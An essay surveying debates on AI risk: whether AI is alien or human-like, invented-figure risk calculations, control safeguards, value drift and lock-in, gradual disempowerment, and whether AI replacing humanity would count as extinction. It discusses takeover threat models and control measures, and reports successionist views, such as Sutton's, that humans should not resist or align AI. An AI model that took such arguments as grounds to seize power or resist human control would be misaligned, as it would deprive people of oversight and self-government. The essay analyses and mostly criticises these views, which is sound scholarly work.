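AI could also go wrong if it served us faithfully but had options we couldn't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines the memoirs of humans who do what ants would want, as ants understand it. In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do.

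Giving the humans more freedom causes a different problem. In another memoir, they feel great satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the ants one at a time and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. Under a stricter arrangement, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can steer a sick ant away from its colony but can't develop a medicine.

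The hospital's score-seeker is safe partly because it does so little, like the humans who only build bridges and spear anteaters. An AI with a wider role would be more useful but harder to direct. Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would have options that human concepts fit poorly, if at all, so our instructions might not apply to them in any sensible way.

Conitzer considers a superintelligence that understands physics and neuroscience but does not know what it is like to be human. An AI with human feelings might not have that problem. But a kind person who suddenly had the powers of a superintelligence would still face choices that no human had ever imagined, and kindness alone would not tell her what to do. Conitzer's argument concerns an AI as far above us as we are above ants. He suspects that many alignment researchers are thinking about a more modest AI, for which their methods may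 be more useful.

### An illustration in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures can illustrate how much the disagreement about human-likeness affects the estimated risk.

risk = P(AI gains decisive power) × P(its aims conflict badly with ours) × P(constraints fail)

Each probability applies only if the previous conditions are met. "Decisive power" means enough power to take control of the world if nothing held the AI back. The constraints are whatever might still hold it back, such as other AIs or rules it has learned to follow.

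| Assumption | Decisive power | Aims conflict | Constraints fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is alien | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| AI is human-like | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| AI is human-like, with human vices | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Someone who thinks the alien and human-like views are equally likely would average 0.20 and 0.075 to get 0.1375. Using the higher figure for human vices raises the average to 0.175.

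Davidson's point about who seizes power shows how 0.3 could become 0.6. Suppose 30 percent of human-like AIs have aims that conflict badly with ours, and those AIs are 3.5 times as likely as the others to gain decisive power. Among the AIs that gain it, the share with conflicting aims is

(0.3 × 3.5) ÷ (0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.6

The same selection would raise the alien figure from 0.8 to about 0.93, and the alien AI's risk from 0.20 to about 0.23. On these assumptions, a human-like AI would still be safer, but its risk would be about two thirds of the alien AI's, up from less than two fifths.

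The constraints matter just as much to the result. If better safeguards halved the chance that constraints fail, from 0.5 to 0.25, someone undecided between the two views would lower their risk estimate from 0.1375 to about 0.069. That is slightly below the 0.075 they would estimate if they were certain that AI was human-like but the safeguards had not improved.

The table leaves out any effect of human-likeness on the other two probabilities. An alien AI might evade more constraints because people failed to predict what it would do. A human-like AI might gain power more easily because it was better at winning people's trust.

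### Which safeguards each view favours

If AIs are human-like, developers have good reason to work on their character. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes starting from humans' innate social and moral drives when designing future brain-like AI. Its author reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, but says nobody yet knows what code would produce the right motives.

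This view also makes it more important to treat AIs well and give them a place within the law. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs' desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people kept destroying and replacing them, took what they produced and frustrated most of their goals. Since human-like AIs could also have human vices, people would want to divide power among them, as constitutions divide it among officials. Hanson favours cheap measures, including legal liability for an AI that suddenly becomes vastly more powerful and insurance against machines taking most jobs. He also supports requiring AI to be trained within secure operating systems, but thought it far too early for strong regulation.

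If AIs are alien, it makes more sense to limit what they can do and how much they want. Carlsmith recommends restricting their opportunities to go rogue, and using AIs that care only about the near future for jobs such as watching for suspicious behaviour. He would also have an AI judge an action by whether it follows its instructions now, even if obeying now means it can't obey later. Limiting opportunities can deter an AI as well as obstruct it, because, as he points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a takeover attempt is rational only if the AI sees a realistic chance of success.

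Some safety measures could backfire if developers are wrong about what kind of AI they have. Tight confinement might give a human-like AI a grievance, while property and legal rights might help an alien one gather the resources for a takeover. Limiting each AI's access to what its job requires is less risky, as is having AIs from different developers check one another's work. A human-like AI would have little reason to resent either measure, and both would make it harder for an alien one to reach systems unrelated to its job, such as a power station.

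## Which view predicts a more stable future?

People who fear AI usually compare it with the future humans would have without it. Part of Hanson's charge of "othering" is that they misjudge this human future. He thinks our human descendants would also develop values we'd find strange, and might also push us aside.

### Strangers either way

Hanson sets out the argument in Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog. It has three assumptions:

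- Human cultures can take very different forms, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- Technology and the economy will probably come to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

If these claims are right, our descendants will soon have very different values whether or not anyone builds AI. If change came fifty times faster than it does now, a person who lived eighty years would see as much of it as now happens in four thousand. People would live alongside descendants who were strange to them and more powerful. Hanson says it is far from certain that older minds would be left to live off their investments.

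Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives examples of technology changing what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, so societies that had valued equality probably came to accept rank. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Neither change required anyone to win an argument. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson says recent changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason".

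Hanson sees a sudden AI takeover as a faster version of the same process. The descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, and a single conquering AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it overtakes. A reader objected that he had not highlighted another difference, that everybody dies in the takeover. The objection seems fair, because although Hanson says fast cultural change could also end in killing, he gives no reason to think it equally likely.

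Most people who responded to him said they worried more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because such humans would still share far more of our values. He complains that they could hardly explain why. One explanation is that inborn drives limit how far culture can change human values, at least until people edit their own genes or brains. A child in any society gets hungry and bored and becomes attached to whoever looks after her. All the cultural variety that anthropologists have recorded lies within the limits set by these drives, but an AI has no such limits unless its training supplies them.

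In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, a reply that appears to be Hanson's says the main difference with AI is that some things might happen sooner. A reader had already said the worry was exactly this speed, since society might not adapt in time. Speed also affects who is harmed, because nobody alive today will have to bargain with strange descendants who arrive in a thousand years.

The online exchange *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* includes a blunter summary of Hanson's position, which says that we should be fine with machines murdering us in the next decade because we can't preserve our values anyway. A reply in the exchange points out that Hanson expects AIs to keep many of our features even after they become very strange, and adds that earlier humans would not have endorsed the drift of human values either.

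### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified hunter-gatherers or ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect on them. But he accepts Hanson's account of history for the sake of argument. If human values would drift even without AI until our descendants made a world as worthless to us as one full of paperclips, anyone who wants the future to have value would have a reason to exert more control over it, including over the values of future humans. Hanson uses this history to make people less worried about AI, but it could equally make them more worried about other humans. Carlsmith notes that the danger of being murdered is a separate matter.

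Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad that whatever created them did not create someone with different values instead. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more Greek. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Suppose we could convince him that nobody is by nature another person's property. Then preventing later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this account, the Greeks were right not to interfere with our values, because their own reasoning could have led them to the same values.

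Hanson can't use that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith replies that this means advising us to accept a future that would horrify us even after full reflection, and asks why that would be good.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson concedes that it may be worth considering whether to create central powers that allow only widely approved changes, though he denies that AI is the underlying problem. In his blog post, he fears that under such powers people would reject each new technology until progress stopped. His example is nuclear power, which he says the public in effect voted against fifty years ago after getting an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future.

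The control Carlsmith has in mind should leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, rather than fix today's opinions in place. He also denies that influencing who comes to exist is the same as brainwashing them. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. This does nothing to Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that current AI training looks less like choosing a button, so it raises a much more serious worry about brainwashing. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort with anyone presuming to choose the values of future people.

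### How values could change between AIs

AI generations could follow one another faster than human ones, so how each gets its values from earlier ones matters a great deal. Developers often train a new model partly on text that older models wrote. Common habits pass on easily this way, but rare ones can disappear. Suppose a moral scruple shows up in one answer in a thousand, and the next model learns from a thousand answers. The chance that none of them contains the scruple is 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real training sets are much larger, but some scruples are also much rarer. People learn from chatbots too, so a model's habits can also reach later models through human writing.

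Markets also affect which values survive. In his April 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson expects AI firms and their customers to choose AIs' values, roughly speaking, because most of the harm from mistakes falls on them. If customers prefer how one model behaves, its developer will run more copies and base the next version on it. But customers can select only for what they notice, and harm to other people may not put them off. Rivalry between companies or states also affects which values survive, since an AI that hesitates to use a dirty trick may lose to one that doesn't. The same pressures would act on uploads.

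Developers can also edit a model's values deliberately, perhaps to repair earlier drift. A change that people choose after careful thought isn't drift, but even a small edit can have large effects. In Baines and colleagues' test, set in an imaginary shipping business, changing 2 percent of the training examples was enough to turn a model from its charter towards profit.

Once AIs design other AIs, all of this could happen with less human attention. An AI with settled aims would usually want its successor to share them, since a successor with different aims might work against it. But if it were no better at instilling values than today's developers, it could produce a successor it disapproved of.

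### How values could stop changing

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible for institutions to pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say their Forethought paper is mostly about what would be feasible, not how likely it is. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, such as human extinction or the creation of a world government that can never change its principles.

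A lasting institution would need an accurate record of its values. Writing is a poor record because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and ask it about each new case. That mind could be an emulation or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

Computers can keep such a record intact by storing several copies and going with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent chance *p* of getting a particular item wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is

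3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each copy independently has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being corrupted, the chance that most of three copies are corrupted is about 0.0003, and with five copies it falls to about 0.00001. If the institution regularly repairs the damaged copies, errors don't build up. It would also keep copies in more than one building, since a meteor could destroy every copy in one. None of this helps if the founders recorded the wrong values, because the system will preserve those just as reliably.

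An AI could also have a perfect record of the founders' values and still gradually stop acting on them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change them. If AI minds are similar, they may drift as they learn. The Forethought paper suggests ways to limit this drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values, tell it only what it needs to know, and have it debate other copies that learned the facts differently. It could frequently reset AIs that do routine work. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if the ban ended progress in philosophy.

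The institution would then have to survive its enemies. Past regimes have fallen because leaders died, soldiers changed sides or foreigners invaded. AIs don't age, and an army of AIs that shared the institution's aims would not change sides. An institution that already dominated the world could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building rival weapons. Aging may matter less than it seems, though, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in the paper, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

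All this depends on being able to give AIs the intended values. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that people could learn to do this with enough time and effort, but don't predict that they will. They are less sure about preventing drift than about preserving information. Even so, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation. Holden Karnofsky is more doubtful about the case for lock-in that he made in his "most important century" series. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he counts it among the series' weakest points and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

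People might want more stability for ordinary reasons. If AGI compresses decades of political and technological change into a year, leaders may need a much more stable society to keep power, or even to survive, for the rest of their natural lives. Once they have set up the surveillance and treaties, making the arrangement last for centuries may take little extra effort. Some stability would also be welcome. A society could protect basic rights permanently while leaving everything else open to voting and moral reflection, which would satisfy Carlsmith's wish to leave room for progress.

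The classic alien-agent view allows for the more stable future. An agent with a single explicit goal, stored apart from everything else it knows, could keep learning forever without changing what it wants. It would also have a reason to protect that goal. That stability would be a disaster if the goal were to count grains of sand. An AI with a human-like mind would be more likely to change its values, for better or worse, unless somebody reset it. Language models are probably closer to the human case, since researchers have not found their values stored in one separate place.

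### A calculation with invented figures

If each generation keeps a share *f* of what matters in the previous generation's values, then *f*ⁿ remains after *n* generations. The table compares human and AI lineages over 25 years.

| Line | Generations | Share kept each time | Share left after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AIs, each learning from the last | 50 | 0.99 | about 0.61 |
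| Exact copies of one AI | any number | 1 | 1, errors included |

Each AI generation loses a tenth as much as a human generation, but the AI line loses far more in total because a new generation arrives every six months. To match the human line, each AI generation would have to keep about 99.8 percent of what it inherits.

The calculation assumes that a single number can measure what matters, that every generation loses the same share, and that nobody rediscovers lost values or adds good new ones. Assuming a constant loss is clearly too simple. Over a thousand years, it would leave humans with only 1.5 percent of their original values (0.9⁴⁰), but we can still recognise much of what mattered to people in the year 1000. Some values, including those closest to our inborn drives, must fade much more slowly than others.

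The loss builds up only because each AI learns from the one before. If developers trained every new AI from the same original human sources, and each attempt lost 1 percent, the fiftieth AI would still keep 99 percent. Training each AI on the original human writing might therefore do more for stability than taking great care with each handover from one AI to the next.

Exact copying doesn't guarantee stability either, because the mix of AIs can change even if no individual AI does. Suppose 99 percent of AIs are scrupulous and 1 percent are ruthless, and all of them copy themselves perfectly. If each ruthless AI makes 10 percent more copies per generation than each scrupulous one, ruthless AIs will make up about 54 percent of the population after fifty generations. So the stability of AI values depends on how AIs are copied and which ones get copied most, as well as on whether their ancestors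 were human.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose control of the future gradually, without a revolt or any AI that wanted one. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) proposed this idea and called it gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect it to happen. In the economy, AIs replace workers and later decision-makers. In culture, AIs produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI comes to run a state that is efficient but no longer gives citizens real influence.

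The argument is that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a newspaper has to interest its readers. If machines can do everything better and more cheaply, institutions that ignore people may outcompete those that don't. It makes little difference whether the machines are human-like, because even a kind AI clerk may work for a ministry that no longer needs the public.

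Hanson describes part of this process in his April 2023 Quillette essay. AIs might slowly come to own a larger share of the world's wealth if they are more patient or productive than humans, or better protected from theft. They might also collect what economists call agency rents, the extra an agent can take for itself when its employer can't see exactly what it is doing, as when a manager books needless first-class flights. Hanson notes that some people fear these rents would grow as AIs became cleverer than their owners, but he says economists have so far found no support for that.

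Humans could become much richer while this happened. If they started with 90 percent of all wealth, and theirs grew by 5 percent a year while the AIs' grew by 10 percent, then after fifty years humans would be more than eleven times as rich but would own only about 47 percent of the total. Hanson accepts that humans might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation. He points out that critics object to this even if AIs earned their position under the same rules that humans use now.

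Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In both, each harm makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts them. He objects that people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. For example, a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a major social conflict before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from reactions like these as well as from the technology itself.

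Jedlička is probably right that people would resist becoming irrelevant. But resistance works best while institutions still depend on the people resisting. A strike puts pressure on a factory only if the factory needs the strikers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd only if the army still uses soldiers. The negative feedback he describes would therefore have to come early. Even then, it might not make the future more stable, since he expects history to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

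Biological people might not be safe even if AIs shared their values. Digital minds could be conscious, want freedom and have the same morals as we do, perhaps because they are emulations. People might grant them the right to own property and vote because it seemed wrong to refuse. Such minds could multiply quickly and might soon legally outvote everyone else.

Digital minds might also need far fewer resources than we do to live equally good lives. If a small group today needed everyone else to spend a trillion dollars on them to live well, many people would pay something, but some would say that the money could do much more good elsewhere, and might favour letting the group die out humanely. Even with human values, digital minds in a similar position could reason the same way about us.

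Digital minds might also have reasons to keep supporting humanity. If this took only a tiny fraction of their resources, they would have little to gain by stopping. They might feel towards us as people feel towards grandparents, or respect our property because they respect the law. People could also try to keep a separate jurisdiction on Earth and let digital minds govern themselves elsewhere. That would work only as long as the stronger side kept to the agreement, and a great many generations of digital minds might pass in one human lifetime.

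### A successor that can adapt

Hanson has lately become more worried about where human culture is going without AI. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says that cultures now change faster from within, face weaker selection and differ less from one another than they did a few centuries ago. He is concerned with norms and status markers that a whole society has to share, which improve only when entire societies compete, unlike songs or gadgets, which people can easily try out separately. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* explains that wealth and peace now keep nearly every culture alive, so bad norms rarely die out with the societies that hold them. Differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to work.

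Hanson thinks falling fertility is one result, and he expects population to fall soon too. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Hanson, Faggella reports Hanson's warning that the present world order will probably collapse unless it changes course radically, and that a more adaptive successor will replace it. In this version of his argument, the human future without AI isn't stable enough to be a safe alternative.

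Robin Hanson considers two remedies, both of which he calls long shots. One is to use markets to estimate how well a group will be doing in a few centuries, and to reward or punish its leaders as the estimate changes. The other is more capitalism. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, on Overcoming Bias, he says technology and commerce seem to have healthy cultural evolution because capitalism drives them.

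AI makes Hanson somewhat more optimistic. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people who don't want capitalism to control more of their own lives may still let it control the lives of AIs. Competition could then keep AI cultures adaptive. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs too much and give them protections from the market like those humans have. They could also prevent it if they fear AIs too much and require them to be "aligned" with human culture, which would stop better-adapted cultures from evolving. This fits his view in Quillette that people should let their artificial descendants choose what to become. It fits less well with the idea that these descendants will carry on our love of laughter and democracy, because whether they kept it would depend on the market.

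Several readers asked what Hanson means by "adaptive". An AI can make money for its owner without helping human culture spread or helping people have children. One reader thought the obvious adaptation for AIs would be to cut humans out. Another pointed out that modern capitalist societies have very low birth rates, which suggests that capitalism may contribute to the problem it is supposed to solve. In a separate thread on Overcoming Bias, readers discussed a definition on which a trait is adaptive if it makes the lineage carrying it more common, but they disagreed about whether the lineage was the culture or its members.

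An AI civilisation could be stable without being at all kind to humans. If Hanson is right, market selection might prevent such a civilisation from collapsing, but it would preserve whatever helped AIs pay for their computing. Kindness to humans would last if paying customers wanted it. If humans' share of wealth shrank, fewer AIs would earn their income by being kind to them.

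## If AI replaced humanity, would that be extinction?

An AI civilisation might last for millions of years without any humans. People who agree on every detail of that future can still disagree about whether humanity went extinct, because they disagree about who counts as "us".

### Who has to survive

In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. If AIs killed everyone, that would be a terminal extinction, but it would be a final one only if AIs did not count as our successors.

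Most definitions of existential risk leave room for successors. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined such a risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His later version, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, refers to its potential for "desirable" development. He left out *Homo sapiens* on purpose. He thought it need not be a catastrophe if people changed themselves so much that they became a new species.

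The word "desirable" matters because a machine that turns planets into paperclips is intelligent and comes from Earth. If it also counts as life, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and the outcome is a catastrophe only because nothing desirable follows.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As Convergence Analysis explains, he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we gave rise to new kinds of moral agent, he would count them as part of "humanity".

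Greaves (2023) puts more weight on whether the successors can feel. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, she argues that the loss of humanity would matter even to someone with no special loyalty to humans, because humans are unusually intelligent and have an unusually high capacity for well-being. From this impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AIs with both properties replaced us. Replacement by unfeeling AIs might not be one either, if they went on to create many other beings with good lives. To cover disasters other than extinction, Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

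An AI that felt nothing but could follow a moral argument and act on it might therefore belong to humanity in Ord's sense. On Greaves's view, its survival would have little value unless it benefited beings who could feel.

Keeping our species alive may not be enough to preserve humanity either. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. People would still be *Homo sapiens* but could no longer make music or scientific discoveries. She also imagines a disaster that leaves only one man and one woman alive, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. Many people would say that humanity had ended in both cases.

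### Could an AI be one of us?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli assumes that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own survival. If so, we have to know what kind of thing each of us is to know what threatens us. If some AIs could be things of that kind, a future in which only they survived might not always count as our extinction.

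According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while according to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together over time by such things as memory, character and plans. The usual way to test these views is to imagine a brain transplant. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body and her memories went with it, many people would say she had moved too, which suggests that she is not simply her original organism.

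Animalism implies that no machine without a biological body can be one of us. But animalists already have trouble with ordinary evolution, because our distant descendants might belong to a new species and still speak some of our languages. Animalists could include these descendants by widening "us" to cover any organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*.

Sauchelli tests this wider version with another case, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts. On the wider version of animalism, humanity has then gone extinct, even if these people later return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would deny that this is extinction. If so, the psychological approach suits them better.

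On that approach, the answer depends on what a mind needs. If the relevant mental states require living tissue, digital AIs can't be some of us. If functionalism is true, a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of, and a suitable AI might qualify. The approach also adds an unfamiliar existential risk. If continuous memory is essential to each of us, an event that wiped everyone's memory could end our existence even if every body stayed alive.

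Sauchelli's argument is convincing about what kind of thing we are, but weaker about what would count as one of us. A conscious visitor from another planet would also have a mind with memories and plans, but its survival would not mean that we had survived. On most psychological theories, a particular woman survives only if some later mind continues hers. An accurate emulation might do that, although two emulations could exist at once, and they couldn't both be her. An AI trained on the writing of millions of people would not continue any of their minds.

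Humanity can survive without any particular person, since everyone who was alive in 1800 is dead. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. But how the replacement happens also matters. An orchestra can change all its players over fifty years and remain the same orchestra, because the new players learn from the old ones. If strangers murdered the players, stole their sheet music and performed it beautifully, few people would say the orchestra had survived.

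AIs that joined human society gradually, with people's agreement, would therefore have a better claim to continue humanity than identical AIs that seized power. Sauchelli also thinks the history matters. If AIs tried to save people from an environmental disaster and failed, their survival might be better for humanity than leaving no successors. A violent takeover might still be a catastrophe, even if the AIs counted as part of humanity.

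### Four futures

The table applies these definitions to four futures. The emulations in these futures are accurate and conscious, and the optimisers are powerful machines that pursue some goal without feeling anything. In the last future, people live comfortably but can never regain control.

| What would have to be lost | Only emulations survive | Only conscious AIs with human-derived values survive | Only unconscious optimisers survive | Humans survive without power |
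|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Lost | Lost | Lost | Not lost |
| *Homo sapiens* and all successors | Not lost | Not lost | Depends on whether they count as successors | Not lost |
| Earth-originating intelligent life, or its desirable future | Not lost | Not lost | Lost, if nothing desirable follows | Depends on how much of that future needs human control |
| The potential of humanity, including new moral agents | Not lost | Not lost, if they respond to moral reasons | Lost, unless they respond to moral reasons | Depends on whether the AIs in charge are moral agents |
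| Most of the expected value of humanity's future | Not lost, if their lives go well | Not lost, if their lives go well | Lost, unless they create others with good lives | Depends on how many beings live, and how well |
| All of us, if we are organisms | Lost | Lost | Lost | Not lost |
| All of us, if we are minds that a machine could have | Not lost | Perhaps not lost | Lost | Not lost |

If emulations replaced humanity, that would be extinction under biological definitions of humanity but not under definitions based on minds or values. Replacement by unconscious optimisers would be extinction under nearly every definition, so people can agree to avoid it without first agreeing on what humanity is.

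The last column gives an odd result if AIs that respond to moral reasons rule the world and keep people well fed but powerless. On Ord's wording, these AIs are part of humanity, so one could say that humanity is still in charge, though the people they rule might disagree. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem because, as Sauchelli reports, they count a loss of autonomy as one way for humanity not to survive.

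*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways, described by the philosopher Adam Bales, that AIs might leave people powerless. They might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by leaving them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise people by deciding humanity's future in their place. A prosperous family in a well-run AI state could suffer only the third. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. The family might run its own household as it liked but have no influence on whether the state goes to war.

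People now argue openly about this future. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an unnamed employee of a large AI company expects humans to be permanently disempowered under an AI he hopes will be benevolent. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he fears it less than everyone dying. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi uses "handoverism" for plans to let AIs take charge. He believes that AI companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Boaz Barak, whom Zvi quotes, thinks people should keep control by using AIs to monitor other AIs.

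### Who would welcome a successor?

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They accept a future without us, and some look forward to it. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it is wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values.

The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton compares AIs to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and we should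 not resist it.

A child is a person and can't kill everyone, so parents don't want such a button, though they may still want the police to stop a grown son who attacks people. People who object to being killed also don't usually mean that their DNA is sacred. And we can have reason to resist something inevitable, just as people go to the doctor even though everyone eventually dies.

Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Hanson about adaptive successors, sets a stricter condition. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. This definition gives no reason to hand power to an AI that falls short of the standard, or to one that nobody knows how to assess.

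*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because the thought that AI might destroy humanity is painful, and believing that this would be good, heroic or inevitable makes it less so. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, since a comforting belief can be true.

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a second group. Successionists expect AI built from scratch to displace us, but others want people to become the successors themselves, by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres puts Sam Altman in the second group because of his interest in merging. Some in this group say that ordinary humans could live alongside the new beings. Torres finds that implausible, because humans would use up resources that the new beings wanted and would offer them nothing in return.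 This is a serious worry about what would happen, but it doesn't show that people who hope for coexistence secretly favour extinction.

Public statements can also be ambiguous about whether AI should replace humanity. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that sending superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has little left to do. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humanity. The post doesn't say that humans should die, and it seems inconsistent with Musk's earlier opinions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" at a party in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk replied that he was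 pro-human.

Like Yudkowsky, Nate Soares fears AI but would be happy with very strange successors. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he says he would count it as a win if artificial minds filled the future with their own odd kinds of fun, including kinds he couldn't understand. But he expects the first superintelligent AIs to make the future bleak and joyless by default. He and many successionists agree about which futures would be good but disagree about which is likely.

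Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar distinction with two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have political quarrels, build monuments and make art that might baffle us. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and makes paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere in between, and would judge it by which story it resembled more. He would look for consciousness, separate individuals, art, philosophy and curiosity. A machine with almost any goal would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no reason to make music.

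Alexander doubts that merging with AI would spare us the choice. People have never merged with their cars or laptops, and merging with an AI might require rewiring so much of the brain that it would hardly be the same brain. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for human–AI teams to end before people can merge with AIs.

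### Is it wrong to take our own side?

Bryan Caplan thinks that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. His disagreement with Hanson is unusually precise because, as Econlib (2016) records, he persuaded Hanson to score several futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best:

| Future | Hanson's score |
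|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the age of emulations | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled that imminent human extinction lowered the score by only a tenth of a point. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point would be an enormous harm if the whole future was enormously valuable. He is right about the arithmetic. Suppose the scale runs from nothing to the value of 1,000 trillion good lives. A tenth of a point is then worth 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. The more important disagreement is about whether emulations can compensate for dead humans at all. Hanson thought Caplan's horror made sense only if moral value depended on which atoms a creature was made of.

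One can reject that idea about atoms and still favour humans. Most people would save their own child before two strangers without believing their child was made of better material. According to Sauchelli, Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that the beings who carry on are human. Sauchelli objects that she needs to explain why such kinship should influence our choices.

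It is fair to ask people to justify preferring humans when they are deciding what sort of beings should exist in a thousand years. It is less fair when someone is deciding whether to defend her family, because families and friendships already give people reasons to protect one another. Partiality towards humans is also a poor excuse for cruelty. A parent may favour her own child, but she may not torture other children, and the same would hold for AIs that could suffer.

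### Why consciousness matters so much

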